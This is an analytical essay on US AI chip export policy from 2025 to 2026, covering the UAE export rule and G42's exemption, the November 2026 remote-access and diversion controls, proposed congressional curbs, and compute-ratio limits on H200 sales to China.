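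Humain received some chips in December. G42 had received only a "first batch", of unknown size, by July 2026.

In early March 2026, Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Soliman's *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf's AI Ambitions* (2026). Amazon's servers in both countries were still offline in July, when Iranian missiles hit its sites in Bahrain again. The war also disrupted ports, raised insurance costs and made it harder to attract foreign engineers. Leber and his co-authors thought that even a six-month construction delay and modest extra costs would probably make data centres in the Emirates less profitable than American ones.

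Soliman nevertheless opposed moving AI work out of the region. Alexander (2026) was also fairly optimistic in *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*. The Gulf still had cheap energy and plenty of capital, and satellite images suggested that work on the Abu Dhabi campus was continuing. But the war weakened the argument that hosting American data centres would make the Gulf states safer.

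### The July 2026 rule

BIS then gave the Emirates much of what they had asked for. It moved the country into Country Group A:5, alongside close American allies, in a rule that took effect on 10 July 2026 and appeared in the Federal Register on 14 July. The change made it easier to export military equipment and satellites, as well as chips, to the Emirates.

Joining A:5 did not in itself free the chip trade. BIS kept the licence requirement for AI chips going to the Emirates and exempted a list of approved buyers, as the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out:

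- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or contractors;
- G42 and its affiliate Core42, until 6 April 2027;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

The rule sets no limit on how many chips these buyers can import. G42 and Core42 must become American companies by the April deadline or apply again, but Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) noted that BIS did not define what becoming an American company means.

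BIS also created a faster way onto the list. The commerce secretary has 30 days to decide on a request, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. This addresses Phillips-Robins's complaint about slow reviews, but does so by removing some reviewers. The Defense and Energy departments, which can object to ordinary licences, have no stated role.

He and his co-authors thought the administration had given up control over a strategic asset for very little. G42 could now buy millions of chips and build some of the world's largest data centres without the security conditions attached to its earlier licences, including limits on remote use by Chinese customers. BIS partly restored such limits in November 2026, but the Washington Institute's *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test* still found significant loopholes in the Gulf.

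They found no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concessions on China or Russia. Emirati officials had reportedly promised that G42 would become mostly American-owned, a change similar to what Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had recommended in May 2025. The three accepted that this would give Washington more oversight, but G42 received its exemption before the change of ownership.

BIS justified the decision by citing Emirati support in the war with Iran, more than $1 trillion of investment in the United States, and the Emirates' efforts to control sensitive exports. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, also linked the decision to the Emirates' growing role in American strategy towards Iran. Washington may therefore have got something valuable, but most of it had already happened, and rewarding past help gives a government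 little reason to make further concessions.

The three authors describe access as "near-unfettered". That is accurate for the Emirati government and G42, but other local companies still need licences or approval. G42's exemption is also temporary, so Washington will have another chance to set conditions in April 2027.

A 2025 Lawfare article had made a more hopeful case for the deals. It argued that Washington could use them to steer Gulf money away from Chinese AI, replace the Chinese cloud services that Gulf governments were using, and finance American data centres in poorer countries. Microsoft and G42 were already investing together in Kenya. But the article's case depended on Washington securing commitments in return for chips, and by the three authors' account Washington mostly had not done so.

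### A standstill or a useful brake?

Fourteen months after the Gulf deals, G42 had received only one batch of chips. This looks like the standstill Phillips-Robins predicted, and it happened even though Washington was dealing with only a few buyers.

The delays came from disagreements over China and from Commerce's efforts to collect on investment pledges, and a shortage of staff does not seem to have been the main cause. In June 2025, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy came closer to what happened when they suggested that officials who disliked the deals might slow down licences or add conditions.

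The delay was useful for anyone worried about frontier AI in the Gulf. It kept G42's approved purchases far below the company's original request, and the chips G42 received came with security requirements. The November licences were a fairly good result by the authors' own test, which is the number of chips.

It lasted only until July. The administration responded to the slow licensing by exempting the main buyers, without first setting a general standard for them to meet. Phillips-Robins had expected either a standstill or a lopsided deal, and the Emirates got a standstill and then, on his account, a lopsided deal. A prompt deal with clear concessions would have proved him wrong, but the delays fit his prediction better than his explanation.

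The diffusion rule might have done better on both sales and security. As an approved foreign company, G42 could have bought up to 320,000 H100-equivalents by 2027, far more than its November licence allowed, and would have had to meet permanent security standards. But its Chinese connections might have kept it from qualifying.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) took a middle position, close to Phillips-Robins's own. It saw the Gulf agreements as possible prototypes, but its *U.S. AI Statecraft* argued that Washington needed to fit them into a "coherent, principled, and scalable international framework".

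On the day the Emirati rule was published, Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that the administration no longer planned to replace the diffusion rule. Morgan Lewis expected the Emirati rule to become the template for other partners, and Leber and his co-authors expected Israel and Saudi Arabia to ask for similar treatment. If those two countries get it, the United States will again have a group of favoured countries, but each will have its own list of approved companies and its own conditions.

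## Later export rules and his later proposals, December 2025 to December 2026

The Commerce Department drafted a replacement for the diffusion rule but dropped it before Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that none was coming. In November the administration issued narrower controls instead. Phillips-Robins, meanwhile, turned to how many chips to sell to China and where democracies should build their data centres.

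### The March 2026 draft

Commerce officials had drafted regulations that would have required companies to seek American permission for virtually all AI chip exports to any country, according to Bloomberg's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). Freifeld reported that a foreign company wanting up to 100,000 chips would have needed its government to give Washington assurances. For orders of 200,000 or more, the foreign country might have had to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees.

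TrendForce, a market research firm, relayed a stricter account of the top band from Bloomberg. Under that account, Washington would have approved more than 200,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for one company in one country only if the host country was an ally that offered strict security commitments and "matching" investments. The draft did not specify how large a matching investment had to be.

Those 200,000 chips would equal about 770,000 H100-equivalents, roughly fifteen times the diffusion rule's basic cap for a whole country. The draft was wider than the diffusion rule, since even close allies would have needed permission, but it allowed much larger orders. Phillips-Robins had objected to licensing every country without a general policy. The draft's size bands would have partly met that objection by giving officials such a policy, but they would also have had thousands more applications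 to review.

Commerce said on 5 March that it was discussing how to formalise its approach to the Gulf deals and would not go back to the diffusion rule. It withdrew the draft eight days later. An official told reporters that all discussions had been preliminary, and a former official told Freifeld that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreements within the administration. On 16 March the department invited American companies to form consortia and propose complete AI technology packages for export, as it announced in *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026). The invitation promoted exports but did not settle how many chips a country could buy.

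### The November 2026 rule

The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Neither usually writes such rules.

Its first part deals with rented chips. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, as Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. Chinese companies could therefore legally rent the chips they could not buy.

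BIS now requires a licence for advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go to a data centre that supplies significant compute to companies from China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Foreign subsidiaries of those companies count too. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster, or about 760 H100-equivalents. Operators must add up the compute at linked data centres, so they cannot stay under the limit by splitting a customer's compute between them.

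The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after its chips have arrived. Data centres that already had such customers above the threshold got 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

This is fairly close to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy's May 2025 suggestion for the Gulf, which would have let Chinese customers rent chips but not train advanced models. A customer with 760 H100-equivalents can do useful work but has far too little computing power to train a leading model. Above the threshold, BIS decides case by case, so the effect will depend on how many licences it grants.

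The second part requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, as long as exporters report the shipments. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. BIS also threatened import restrictions and a lower status in the export-control system for countries that tolerate evasion.

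The new system still groups countries, but the November rule lets a country buy freely unless it is on a list, whereas the diffusion rule limited most countries. There are no country caps, and American cloud companies can build as much as they like in the five countries. Phillips-Robins would have kept an overall limit on what such a company could put outside the United States and its close allies.

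### Did smuggling move?

In May 2025, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy predicted that controls on Malaysia and Thailand would push smugglers to India, other parts of Asia or Latin America. BIS has since added Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil to its list, which seems to fit their prediction well.

It is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two had already named Malaysia and Thailand as hotspots. The inclusion of those countries confirms their view of the situation in 2025 but doesn't show where smugglers went next. The licence requirements for all five countries also began on the same day, so if smuggling had already reached Singapore or Brazil, the new controls on Malaysia and Thailand cannot have driven it there. India, the first place the two suggested, is not on the list.

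The list shows where officials see a risk. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) pointed out that BIS published no evidence for its choice of each country. The prediction can only now be properly tested. It would be supported if shipments through Malaysia and Thailand fell and suspicious shipments rose somewhere that still has no licence requirement.

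Their prediction about officials has been more accurate. They expected Washington to keep adding countries one batch at a time, and it has. They also expected a return to tiers, which has not happened. The commerce secretary's power to extend the list may even delay that return by making each addition easier.

Some of the problems had little to do with which countries were on the list. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, was under investigation for supplying Chinese customers with American AI compute. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) recounts reports that Commerce paused the investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and that it delayed blacklisting the company for months. Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on 23 November. A tier system would have had the same problem if officials had been unwilling to act against a particular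 company.

### The defence bill

The Megaspeed affair grew into a spying scandal that also involved Nvidia's leadership, and it strengthened support in Congress for tighter controls. Republicans wanted to add them to the annual defence authorisation bill. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) described the main proposals. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more power over exports of advanced AI chips, and the Chip Security Act would make companies track their chips to prevent smuggling. According to the Saudi newspaper *Al-Eqtisadiah* (2026), the package also includes a third bill, the MATCH Act, and covers chip-making equipment from the Dutch company ASML.

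Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to include the measures, according to The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs* (2026). He was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, but Congress had not released the final text as of 4 December. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, wrote that the package would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell line for at least 18 months. Washington could still license the older H200 case by case, which would leave open how many to sell.

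### How many chips to sell to China

Phillips-Robins had taken up that question a year earlier, after Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. Many former officials were appalled by the announcement. In *Don’t Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, which he wrote alone, Phillips-Robins (2025) argued that the number of chips mattered far more than the decision to sell them.

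He thought the chip posed a risk. It was about 30 percent more powerful than Huawei's best, and Huawei did not expect to match it until late 2027. But the risk depended on how many China bought, because training large models, serving customers and running experiments all take a great many chips. He cited an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that China would buy more than 2 million in a year if the US government set no limit. That would cut the American lead in installed compute from more than 10 to 1 to somewhere between 5 to 1 and 1.2 to 1. A couple of hundred thousand would narrow the lead much less, partly because many would replace chips that Chinese companies would otherwise have smuggled or rented.

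Licences let Washington control how many H200s were sold to China. The Commerce Department could set a quantity and an expiry date for each licence, and withhold the next one until Beijing made progress on another issue, such as rare earth shipments. Phillips-Robins expected the chips to arrive slowly and in small numbers, as they had in the Gulf. He was right at first, since no H200s had reached China by late February 2026.

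He worried most about allies. Washington had asked Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan to give up sales to China for the sake of their common security, and they might now wonder why they should. This made it harder to combine the American sales with a tighter ban on chip-making equipment, the policy he thought those sales most needed.

In January 2026 the administration set a generous limit. Chinese customers could buy up to half as many H200s as American customers, which might still mean 2 million chips. Phillips-Robins and Noah Tan proposed something stricter in AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026). They took the administration's wish to export as given, so their proposal aimed to limit the damage and was not necessarily the policy they would have chosen.

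They wanted two limits. American companies could sell only chips that matched the best ones China was making in large numbers, and sales would stop before the American lead in total compute fell below a target of perhaps 8 or 9 to 1. The first limit would have ruled out the H200, which had about 32 percent more processing power than Huawei's best chip.

The second is arithmetic. Suppose the United States has 10 units of compute and China has 1. If China buys another 0.25 units, it has 1.25, and the ratio falls to 8 to 1. China could therefore buy a quarter as much compute as it already has. This assumes that the exported chips do not reduce American supply. If they would all otherwise have gone to American buyers, the limit would be about 0.22 units.

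Nobody knows the starting ratio, but Phillips-Robins and Tan estimate that it is between 9 and 12 to 1. The amount China could buy changes a great deal within that range. The table shows that amount as a share of the compute China already has.

| Current US lead | Target of 8 to 1 | Target of 9 to 1 | Target of 10 to 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 9 to 1 | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 to 1 | 25% | 11% | 0% |
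| 12 to 1 | 50% | 33% | 20% |

The last column shows the target proposed by Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China. Moolenaar wanted to allow exports only while the American lead in data-centre compute was at least 10 to 1, based on a yearly estimate by the intelligence agencies. Phillips-Robins and Tan doubted that the agencies were suited to this kind of commercial research. They also thought a yearly figure would make mistakes more harmful, because officials would approve or block a year of orders based on one wrong number, and the chips would stay in use for years.

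They admitted their own plan had a similar problem. Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 ranged from 200,000 chips, according to the Trump administration, to about 800,000, according to SemiAnalysis. Analysts would also have to guess how many chips smugglers brought in and how long chips last. The two thought officials who worried more about helping China than about losing sales should choose a cautious ratio.

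Whether rented chips count also matters. Rhodium Group compares American compute with all the compute available to Chinese firms. In its scenarios, the American lead in 2027 is only 6 or 7 to 1 without much tougher enforcement, so a target of 8 to 1 would allow no sales. Tough enforcement against smuggling and remote access, combined with an end to H200 sales, would raise the lead to 12 to 1. A government that wanted to sell chips legally under a ratio would therefore have good reason to stop the illegal trade first.

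Other critics thought even these limits were too strict. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) argued that a blockade made sense only if a short lead could bring a permanent advantage. It held that AI progress had plateaued, so the controls would mainly shut American companies out of the world's largest chip market and leave it to Chinese suppliers. Chinese firms were building good models anyway, including Zhipu's GLM-5, which used only domestic chips.

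The claim about a plateau looks weaker now, because models improved quickly during the rest of 2026. In December, Rhodium Group thought AI systems that could build their successors without human help might be getting close. The commercial argument does not depend on a plateau, but Phillips-Robins had already partly answered it. China's drive for self-sufficiency began long before the chip controls, and Beijing was likely to make companies keep buying from Huawei whatever Nvidia was allowed to sell. Chinese developers said a chip shortage was the main thing holding them back.

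### A coalition of democracies

His next proposal, in *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, June 2026), was about building data centres. The three modelled the value of a 100-megawatt AI data centre over twelve years in ten countries, accounting for chip, construction and electricity costs, taxes, expected revenue and the time it takes to start operating.

Delay had the largest financial effect. A one-year delay would cost an American data centre about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of its total value of roughly $10 billion, because a data centre of this size can earn nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity. Doubling the price of electricity would cost $441 million, and losing typical state tax breaks would cost $338 million.

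The Emirates ranked first among the ten countries, with a typical construction time of 22 months, and the United States second, with 24. Germany ranked last, with 42. A year's delay would drop the United States to fifth place, while a long war with Iran could drop the Emirates to sixth. The authors relied mostly on public data and called their conclusions tentative. The results are very sensitive to demand, since 5 percent more revenue would raise a data centre's value by about 8.5 percent.

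The model changes one part of the May 2025 argument, the warning that subsidies, flexible regulations and lower wages would draw data centres abroad. Low wages make little difference and subsidies have to be very large to matter, because chips and other computing equipment make up about 80 percent of the upfront cost and sell for similar prices everywhere. Flexible regulations still matter because they save time.

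It also gives a reason to prefer advance approval to individual licences, although the authors do not apply this reasoning to export controls. They estimate that even a three-month delay costs about $178 million. A company waiting that long for a chip licence could lose a similar amount, and the first approvals for Saudi and Emirati companies took six months.

The three authors thought the United States would run short of power and political support at home and should not rely too heavily on the Gulf. They proposed a loose coalition of democracies that would speed up approvals for one another's investments, cooperate on critical minerals, do joint research on AI safety and security, and agree on common rules for reporting incidents. They warned that without such a coalition, Washington would face constant pressure to share sensitive technology through "ad hoc bilateral deals".

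The coalition resembles the longer list of favoured countries that Phillips-Robins wanted in 2025. It would include the EU and probably India, which the diffusion rule had put in the middle group. The plan for China also keeps the diffusion rule's basic method of capping compute by country.

But the proposals leave out most of the rules that made the tiers a system. The paper's main international recommendations do not include an export rule, and neither the coalition nor the China plan sets caps for the middle group or a way for countries to earn better access. The proposals do not specify how many chips a country such as Kazakhstan or Kenya, outside the coalition and too small for a special deal, could buy or on what terms.
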